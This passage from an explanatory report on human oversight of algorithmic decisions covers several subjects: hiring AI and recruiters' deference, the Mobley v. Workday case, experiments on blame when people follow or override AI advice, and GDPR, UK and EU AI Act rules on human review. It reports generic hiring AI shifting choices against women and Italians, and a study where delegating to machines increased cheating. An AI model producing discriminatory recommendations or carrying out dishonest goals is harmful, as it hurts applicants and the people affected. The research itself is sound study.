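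The professionals paid little attention to the grades. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They followed the fair and generic versions equally often. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either version, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

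The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. An AI can have this effect even if people usually disregard it. For example, professionals without AI might choose the woman in 53 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman. If a system that favours men changes only 6 of those choices, they choose the woman in 47 pairs and so slightly favour men.

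Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals as averse to algorithms. They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more when its recommendations matched those preferences. Their evidence for this selective deference is weak, because people who chose according to their own tastes would agree more often with an AI that recommended what they already liked, even if they never looked at its advice. When the researchers tested whether professionals' stated preferences mattered more with one kind of AI than with another, or with no AI, they found no difference.

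The Commission has summarised the study in two different ways. One post by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while another (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasises that they followed fair and unfair systems equally often and that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both summaries are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second might think the professionals approved every AI recommendation.

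Several differences could explain why people followed the advice so much less than in Washington. The professionals had money at stake, had written down their own preferences beforehand, and had a list of traits on which the applicants clearly differed. Half of those with AI had also read a warning that it might discriminate, but they followed it no less than the others followed the fair version. Professional experience may have mattered too, but in the Washington experiment people with more hiring experience were no better at resisting biased advice.

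In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never found out whether its recommendations or their own decisions had been right. Bail judges and child-welfare screeners also lack this feedback.

### When overruling the test makes hiring worse

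Ignoring a recommendation is a safeguard only if the person's own choice is better. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, at 131 locations according to an earlier version of the paper. The firms introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with locations that did not yet. The test was much simpler than a modern AI system. Managers learned only whether an applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group, and they could still hire whomever they liked.

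NBER's research summary *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that workers hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer, which matters to firms that constantly have to replace staff. The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring someone from the middle group over someone from the top group.

Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. If exceptions mostly reflected something useful that managers noticed in person, these employees should have stayed at least as long as the others. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information that the test doesn't capture.

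At the firms that recorded hourly output, the researchers found no sign that exceptions made up for shorter stays by raising productivity. But managers were not randomly assigned to make exceptions, so other differences between locations might explain the shorter stays. For example, a location with an unpleasant boss might struggle to attract top-scoring applicants and also lose staff quickly. The results also come from routine jobs, where a test may capture most of what matters.

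Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) reports a field experiment on white-collar hiring. A company trained a model on its own past decisions about applicants. New applicants whom the model rated highly were randomly assigned either to go straight to an interview or to go through ordinary human screening. The candidates the model selected were 14 percent more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer, and 18 percent more likely to accept it. Those hired were also more productive.

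The improvement came largely from people whom human screeners tended to undervalue, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral. The model was trained on those screeners' decisions, but Cowgill argues that it could still learn to recognize these applicants because the screeners were inconsistent. They sometimes gave such people a chance, and the model could learn from how well those people did. If the screeners had always rejected them, the model would have had no successes to learn from and would have copied the bias.

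A larger experiment from 2025 used AI at a different stage of hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more applicants were hired and still in the job after a month. Recruiters also relied more on a standardised test when an AI had done the interview. The AI mainly gathered information for the recruiters, much as the score in Larimer County seems to have summarised a family's history.

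None of these field studies deliberately gave recruiters biased advice, and an employer would have good reason to forbid it. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the Washington experiment, told the university that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible". The evidence that people copy biased recommendations therefore comes from simulations, while studies in real workplaces show people wrongly rejecting useful ones.

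### Can the vendor be liable for the employer's decision?

When a recruiter acts on biased advice, the employer can blame the software, and the software company can reply that the recruiter made the decision. An American lawsuit is testing the software company's argument. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

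Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it only supplied software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the central claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* go ahead. She reasoned that the law applies to an employer's agents as well as to the employer, and that a company can become an agent when employers give it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. She did not decide whether the software had actually rejected anyone, because a judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

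In her order, Lin repeated the established rule that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else, and added that the vendor may be liable too. To show why this was needed, she imagined a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so unless the vendor were liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

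Mobley's remaining case differs from that example. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a summary of the court record, notes that she later included people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. In June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs pursue claims under California law and a claim that the software treats factors such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability.

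More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse and to break up the existing age group. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Part of Workday's case is that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately. The Washington experiment weakens the suggestion that the software is unimportant because a recruiter has the final say, but it can't show what recruiters at Workday's customers did.

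The company also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It says the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This doesn't show that the features had no effect. Most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software an employer uses, so the plaintiffs could have had these results at both groups of employers even if the features had lowered their chances. A useful comparison would measure how often similar applicants succeeded with and without the features.

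Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### A law that depends on the recruiter's discretion

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use an automated hiring tool must get an independent audit for race and gender bias each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. But the law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

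The law therefore covers an employer that gives the score a weight of 40 percent and experience and references 30 percent each, but not one that gives the score 30 percent and the other two 35 percent each. To apply this test, employers must know how much weight their recruiters give to a score. But recruiters themselves may not know, since some of the Washington participants shifted their choices sharply towards the advice and afterwards called it unimportant. A score can also determine which candidates' experience and references a recruiter reads.

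For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for signs of compliance and found published audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer that publishes nothing may have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to exempt its tool. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1,500 a day, according to Mills, but the city has to discover them first. The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025.

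## Who gets blamed when an algorithm-assisted decision goes wrong?

When a rejected applicant complains of discrimination, Workday and the employers that use its software can each blame the other. Many scholars expect judges, doctors and other decision makers to shift blame to algorithms too. They can blame the algorithm if they follow a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, but have to explain themselves if they override one that turns out to be right. If the scholars are correct, following the recommendation is the safe choice even for a person who doubts it.

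Researchers have tested this prediction by describing decisions that went badly and asking people whom they blame, and have found mixed support for it. Mock jurors are much harder on a radiologist who misses something that an AI system found. But following bad advice offers people limited protection from blame at best, and it doesn't seem to protect judges from public blame at all.

### Four possible cases

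| | The algorithm was right | The algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person followed it** | Good outcome, so nobody needs to take the blame | Bad outcome. Prediction: less blame than for deciding alone |
| **The person overrode it** | Bad outcome. Prediction: more blame than for deciding alone | Good outcome, and perhaps some credit for good judgment |

"Right" and "wrong" here describe how the advice looks once the outcome is known. If a tool recommends release for 100 defendants who each have a 10 percent risk of misconduct, about 10 of them will commit misconduct. The advice will look wrong in those cases even if the risk estimates were perfect.

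Most of the experiments describe harm that everyone can see, so they reveal little about blame for needless detention, which usually stays hidden.

### Judges get no cover from the public

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the prediction on judges. In 2021 they gave 2,765 Americans a short story about a judge who sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation. The driver then causes another drunk-driving accident that kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. The story closely resembles one by the legal scholar Harry Surden, who had argued that adopting the recommendation is safer for a judge.

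Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had received advice, whether or not the judge followed it. Compared with a judge who decided alone, blame was higher by 9 percent of the scale for a judge who followed the algorithm and by 6 percent for one who overrode it. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result. They rated each party separately, so they could blame one without excusing another.

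The effects were small, and they didn't change how likely participants were to vote for the judge. A second survey in 2022, with 1,423 new participants, found even smaller differences that could have been due to chance. Together, the results suggest that following or overriding an algorithm does little to change how much the public blames a judge.

When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most put about 33 percent more blame on the judge than those who trusted experts least. The blame an elected judge risks by overriding an algorithm may therefore depend on how much the voters trust experts.

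Ozer and colleagues also found signs that some people see following an algorithm as a failure to do the job. When the judge had followed the algorithm, participants were more likely to say the judge should have relied on personal judgment. Those who said so also blamed the judge more. One commented that judges "hold the office". This explanation is tentative, because the researchers could randomly assign the story but not the participants' opinions about it.

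In the experiment's story, the recommendation came from an algorithm that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed, while in Kentucky it came from a state law. A judge who cites a law may get more sympathy than one who cites an algorithm.

### When people punish defiance

An experiment found the pattern that was missing for judges. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) first asked people to choose between keeping 100 points, which were worth real money, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Before choosing, some had read advice to take either the selfish or the generous option, written by a person or by GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

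A separate group of 633 Americans then saw the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision maker. They spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. This fell by about a fifth, to 4.34, when the decision maker had followed selfish advice, and rose by about an eighth, to 6.12, when the decision maker had ignored generous advice. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no detectable difference.

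Evaluators punished even generous people slightly more if they had ignored selfish advice (about 2.2 points) than if they had received no advice (1.9 points). Some evaluators seem to have punished people for ignoring advice regardless of the outcome.

These results probably differ from those for judges for two reasons. First, a selfish choice is deliberate, and bad advice can make it look less so, whereas the judge in the story made an honest mistake. Second, the evaluators saw every combination of advice and behaviour, which encouraged them to compare, while each participant in the judge experiment read only one story, as a voter reading about one crime would.

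### Doctors who disagree with AI

The best evidence that overriding an algorithm can increase the blame a person faces comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with 50 percent when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75 percent when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

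The penalty for overriding correct advice was therefore about three times as large as the protection from agreeing with wrong advice. Part of this penalty may be reasonable, because the bleed was on the scan, and if an AI system found it, a careful reader might have too. The judge in the drunk-driving story had no such fact to overlook, because the second accident hadn't happened yet.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often the AI is wrong. A system that flags many healthy patients gives a radiologist good reason to disagree with it. Jurors who don't know the error rate may assume it is close to zero, and the researchers found that telling them about errors made them more lenient toward the radiologist. For example, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the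 AI's all-clear results were wrong.

Radiologists can also reduce the penalty by reading a scan both before and after they see the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 follow-up in which 282 participants considered the same brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75 percent of participants said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. That fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

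The patient suffered the same brain damage either way. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who recorded their own judgment first were no better at resisting wrong advice, so doing so may help a doctor's legal position more than it helps patients. It also takes longer, which is a drawback for a hospital that bought the AI to save time.

Two experiments on cancer treatment varied whether the advice was usual or unusual and whether it was accepted or rejected, covering all four combinations. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 Americans recruited in March 2020 judged a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician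 could have made the same decision.

A doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, and one who rejected it scored 3.87. A doctor who accepted advice to give the larger dose scored 5.09, slightly higher than the 4.55 for one who rejected it, although some legal scholars had feared that accepting unusual advice would expose doctors to lawsuits.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts use juries. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points among Americans, down from 1.90 in the first experiment, and 0.72 among the German physicians. No group clearly preferred accepting or rejecting unusual advice.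 The American gap may have shrunk because attitudes to AI changed or because the questions differed slightly.

These two experiments don't isolate the effect of rejecting the AI's advice. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual one, and jurors expect neither, so the low score reflects both. Neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so they can't show whether accepting the advice protects doctors from blame or rejecting it exposes them to more.

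| Experiment and measure | Decided alone | Followed bad advice | Overrode good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozer and colleagues, 2021: blame on the judge | Baseline | Higher by 9% of the scale | Higher by 6% of the scale |
| Ozer and colleagues, 2022: blame on the judge | Baseline | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Leib and colleagues: points spent on punishing a selfish choice | 5.41 | 4.34 | 6.12 |
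| Brown University: share siding with the patient over a missed brain bleed | 56% | 50% | Nearly 75% |
| Tobia and colleagues: reasonableness when the AI advised standard care (higher means less blame) | Not tested | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, Americans: the same measure | Not tested | 5.45 | 4.74 |

### Advisers and organisations

People are willing to blame an algorithm that gave bad advice. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) showed 200 Americans real bail cases from Florida and told them that the judge had followed the advice of either an AI program or a human adviser. Participants blamed the AI and the human adviser about equally, though not heavily, and thought both should have to justify their advice. They considered the human adviser more responsible for the task itself, such as protecting the defendant's rights.

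Participants assigned more blame when the defendant was released than when bail was denied, both in this experiment and in a companion one in which the AI or a human judge made the decision. That fits the idea that mistakes of leniency attract more attention. But Lima and colleagues asked only about the adviser, so their results don't show whether the judge was blamed less for following the advice. The drunk-driving experiment suggests that people can blame both an algorithm and a judge.

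Organisations don't seem to escape blame either. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, asked 2,483 people in the Netherlands about discrimination by a public body. Participants held the organisation just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a person had, but they held it more responsible for an algorithm it had developed itself than for one developed externally. An agency worried about its reputation therefore has a reason to buy its algorithm from a company, even if it could build a better one.

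### The moral crumple zone

Reputational cover depends on blame moving from the person to the algorithm, but blame can also move the other way. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong.

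A judge with reputational cover has a real choice and escapes some of the blame for it, whereas an operator in a moral crumple zone has hardly any choice and takes blame that belongs to the designers or the organisation. A reviewer could expect cover and end up in a crumple zone. Suppose an agency gives staff 20 seconds to approve each decision a system proposes. A reviewer may feel safe if they approve everything, but when a bad decision comes to light, the agency can say that a person checked it.

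The Milwaukee prosecutor was partly in this position. Critics faulted her bail request for departing from a risk assessment she had never seen, but she did choose how much bail to request.

Observers tend to hold the human responsible when the cause of a failure is unclear. Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to judge a bank employee whose two-member team had made a harmful lending decision. In one experiment, 602 people rated the employee's responsibility at about 65 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system, compared with 51 to 54 when the teammate was a person. In another, 601 people judged either themselves or someone else, and those judging someone else gave ratings of 64 with an AI teammate and 55 with a human one.

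Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as less free to choose its actions. They didn't preregister their analysis plans, though the effect appeared in all four experiments. The story didn't specify how much control the employee had. The results therefore show that people lean towards blaming the human, but a moral crumple zone also requires that the human couldn't have prevented the harm.

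The human who absorbs the blame may even be the victim. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented 199 American mock jurors with fictional incidents involving generative AI, including a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. About a third of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system.

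Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim instead of the company. This happened in 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated it. The range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but the finding does show that a rule against blaming the machine won't automatically direct the blame to the company behind it.

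### How responsible decision makers feel

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, none of the six possible actions could have prevented the final crash, though some looked plausible. Even so, a choice of two options was enough to keep people feeling responsible for it. An employer could exploit this by giving staff a choice between options that all lead to the same result.

Participants with a single option made better decisions than everyone else, but they also felt less responsible. Cutting the options from six to four or two reduced neither feelings of responsibility nor, detectably, the number of poor decisions. Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Those with a single option didn't hold the system's developer any more responsible than the others did, so they had not simply shifted their responsibility to the developer.

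In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had participants divide money between themselves and others, deciding jointly with either another person or a computer. They found no difference in how responsible or guilty participants felt, and no reliable difference in how selfishly they behaved. This is a useful check on the bank experiments, where people with an AI teammate claimed more responsibility but only imagined the situation.

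*Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether people are more likely to hand over decisions to an algorithm when the decisions are unpleasant, as one would expect if they wanted to escape responsibility. In the 2018 experiment, 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany predicted how well employees would perform, either to choose whom to promote or whom to dismiss, and could let an algorithm make the predictions instead. Twenty-five percent used the algorithm for dismissals and 21 percent for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

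Distrust of the algorithm mattered more. Among participants who first saw it make some predictions, including mistakes, 15 percent used it, compared with 30 percent of the others. Its predictions were about as accurate as the participants' own. But nobody was going to lose a job or confront the participants over the decision, so they had little blame to avoid. Maasland and Weißmüller also measured participants' choices rather than how responsible they felt, so their result is weak evidence about managers who have to dismiss someone they know.

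### Handing over the whole decision

Delegating a decision to an algorithm may protect people from blame more than following its advice does. A judge who follows a recommendation still makes an order about a particular defendant, while a person who delegates lets the machine act. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a harmful outcome that an AI system had produced after a harmless contribution from its user. They blamed the AI more than the user and rated it better able to foresee the harm, at 68 out of 100 compared with 38 for the user. The user apparently received less of the blame because the AI did the harmful part itself.

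*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person. Leib and colleagues found no such advantage to using a machine when it only gave advice.

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to carry out tasks in which cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or choose the machine's training data than when they had to spell out the rules. With a general goal, they could get the dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. This difference appeared whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

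A common explanation is that delegating makes people feel less guilty, but the amount of cheating doesn't measure guilt directly. The finding applies better to an official who tells an AI agent to clear a backlog and never looks at the individual decisions. It shouldn't be extended to bail or child-welfare screening, where a person decides each case and the algorithm only advises.

### Acting on the blame they expect

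The survey results seem to conflict with what happened in Kentucky, where judges became more lenient when a recommendation appeared to protect their reputations. If the public blames a judge just as much for following bad advice, the recommendation shouldn't have made judges feel safer.

The two findings are compatible if judges act on the blame they expect. A judge has to guess how voters would react to a crime that hasn't happened. Suppose a judge believes that a recommendation to release will cut the blame for a mistake by a third, when it will make no difference. That judge will release the same extra defendants as one whose belief is correct.

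Decision makers seem to hold mistaken beliefs of this kind. Leib and colleagues cite research in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred advice from people to advice from algorithms, presumably because they thought a human adviser would take more of the blame. But in the experiment Leib and colleagues ran, the source of the advice made no difference to the punishment. This is only a hint, because their experiment was about how much to give to charity, which is very different from the decisions managers make.

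Officials may also be concerned about blame from supervisors or legislators rather than the public. Elected judges do answer to the public, but participants in the drunk-driving experiment read a neutral description, whereas an opponent's advertisement can mention only the warning that the judge ignored. Some of Kentucky's judges may also have followed the recommendation out of obedience or to save effort, rather than to avoid blame.

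Researchers could measure the gap between expected and actual blame by giving judges the drunk-driving story and asking them to predict the public's ratings. They could also vary whether the recommendation came from a state law or a private company, and collect ratings from legislators and court supervisors. If judges expected much more protection from blame than the public gave them, that would support the idea that they act on a mistaken belief, unless legislators gave them the protection they expected.

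In a second study, researchers could tell some randomly chosen judges the public's ratings and then compare their decisions with those of other judges. Judges who had followed release recommendations to protect themselves from public blame should follow them less often after learning that doing so gave them no protection, while those who were obeying the law or saving effort should not change their behavior. Since this could lead to real people being jailed, researchers would do better to start with hypothetical cases.

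Court records could show whether a release recommendation protects judges from blame in practice. Among Kentucky defendants who committed a serious crime after release, researchers could compare those who had scored just low enough for the recommendation with those who had just missed it. If the recommendation protected judges, they should have faced less hostile press coverage and fewer election challenges over the defendants who had one. The risk label changes at the same score, so the researchers would need to account for its effect by using cases from before the law, as Albright did. Serious crimes by released defendants are also rare, so a convincing answer would probably take many years of records from several states.

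## What does the law ask of the human reviewer, and does it work?

Officials and employers worry about blame from courts and regulators as well as from the public. Courts and regulators often assign responsibility by asking whether a person made or checked the decision. In American sentencing, a judge's involvement can make it lawful to use a doubtful tool. Under European data protection law, human involvement can exempt a company from special rules on automated decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight. But a reviewer's presence is weak evidence that the reviewer influences the outcome.

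### Warnings for the judge

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing file included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

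Loomis appealed. He couldn't check the scores because the tool's maker treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that the tool relied on data about groups rather than facts about him, and that it took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. The file must also warn in writing, among other things, that the method is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

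The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the court accepted this. But people can misjudge how much advice has influenced them, as some participants in the University of Washington's hiring experiment did.

The warnings don't seem to help much either. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested them in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), with 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants considered real past cases, saw a machine's prediction and decided whether to grant bail. The court's warnings changed their estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer wording made no difference. When the researchers combined graphic warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy, participants followed the advice less, but mostly where the advice was closer to the truth. Judges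 may respond differently from jurors, but the study tested the court's remedy directly and found no sign that it works.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the result, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

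These restrictions don't apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision, so an organisation can gain by adding a reviewer who does very little. But the Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines warning that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

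The rule is easiest to enforce when there is no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. According to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), no human reviewed the deactivations in that period, and Uber has appealed. If an employee had clicked "approve" on each suspension, the regulator would have had to decide whether those clicks counted as review.

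In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case where a person was involved in the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

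The ruling makes the company that produces a score responsible even though someone else issues the refusal. The American judge in the Workday case reached a similar result on different legal grounds, treating a software vendor as a possible agent of the employer.

The court didn't say how to measure strong reliance. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Like an override rate, this agreement rate doesn't show how many of those applicants the bank would have refused without the score. The ruling also doesn't directly cover police tools such as VioGén, because a separate EU directive governs data processing for law enforcement.

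### A gate or a switch

Laws also differ in the role they give the human reviewer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a gate, whose approval is required for any decision, from a switch, who can step in and change a process that otherwise runs by itself. By this test, a reviewer whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate even if they sign everything. Many people read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, while Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act's oversight duty requires a switch who is prepared and able to intervene well.

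One person may have to do both jobs, which Baum and Laux regard as a design problem. The problem appeared in Allegheny County, where screeners resisted many wrong scores in individual cases but didn't discover the fault that caused them.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have been freer to make significant decisions automatically, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The new Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A human may therefore review a decision only after it is made, and only if the person affected knows enough to ask.

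British law now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, applies this definition to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. Helping to design the scoring model doesn't count as meaningful involvement by a manager, and involvement must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly". An employer whose recruiters read only the applications that pass a software filter would fail this test for everyone the filter rejected.

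American legislators have not settled on a standard. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds that some bills forbid "solely relying" on AI, some require a human to be the "final" decision maker, and others call for "review", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review". The bills often leave unclear whether a human must make the initial decision or only hear an appeal.

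### The AI Act's duty to stay aware

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

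Article 14 also says overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on a system automatically or too much, which it calls automation bias. The term covers more than following advice that other information shows to be wrong. It also includes habits of reliance that no single case would reveal.

Awareness alone is a weak remedy, judging by the jurors' response to Wisconsin's warnings. In the European Commission's own experiment, warned professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as others followed a fair one. Training with practice cases might work better, but these studies didn't test it.

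Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so nobody can study how it works in practice. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

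### Why presence is not enough

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes that existing law doesn't adequately protect people from harm by AI. It says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop doesn't amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee wants a reviewer who is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

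Independence is a demanding standard. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who formed their own view first still gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. But a reviewer gains nothing from a tool that never influences them. A regulator applying the committee's standard would have to determine whether a reviewer had learned from the tool or deferred to it, which researchers have struggled to do even in controlled experiments.

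The committee also found that technology companies are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary, adds that regulators can't test systems before release or block dangerous ones. If a tool's developer makes the main decisions about it, the human reviewer can correct individual results but can't fix the design. The committee therefore wants duties at every stage of development and use, and official approval before anyone deploys a high-risk system.

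These are proposals. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations in the report. The government's response was due by 14 November 2026 but hadn't appeared by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### Green's case against oversight policies

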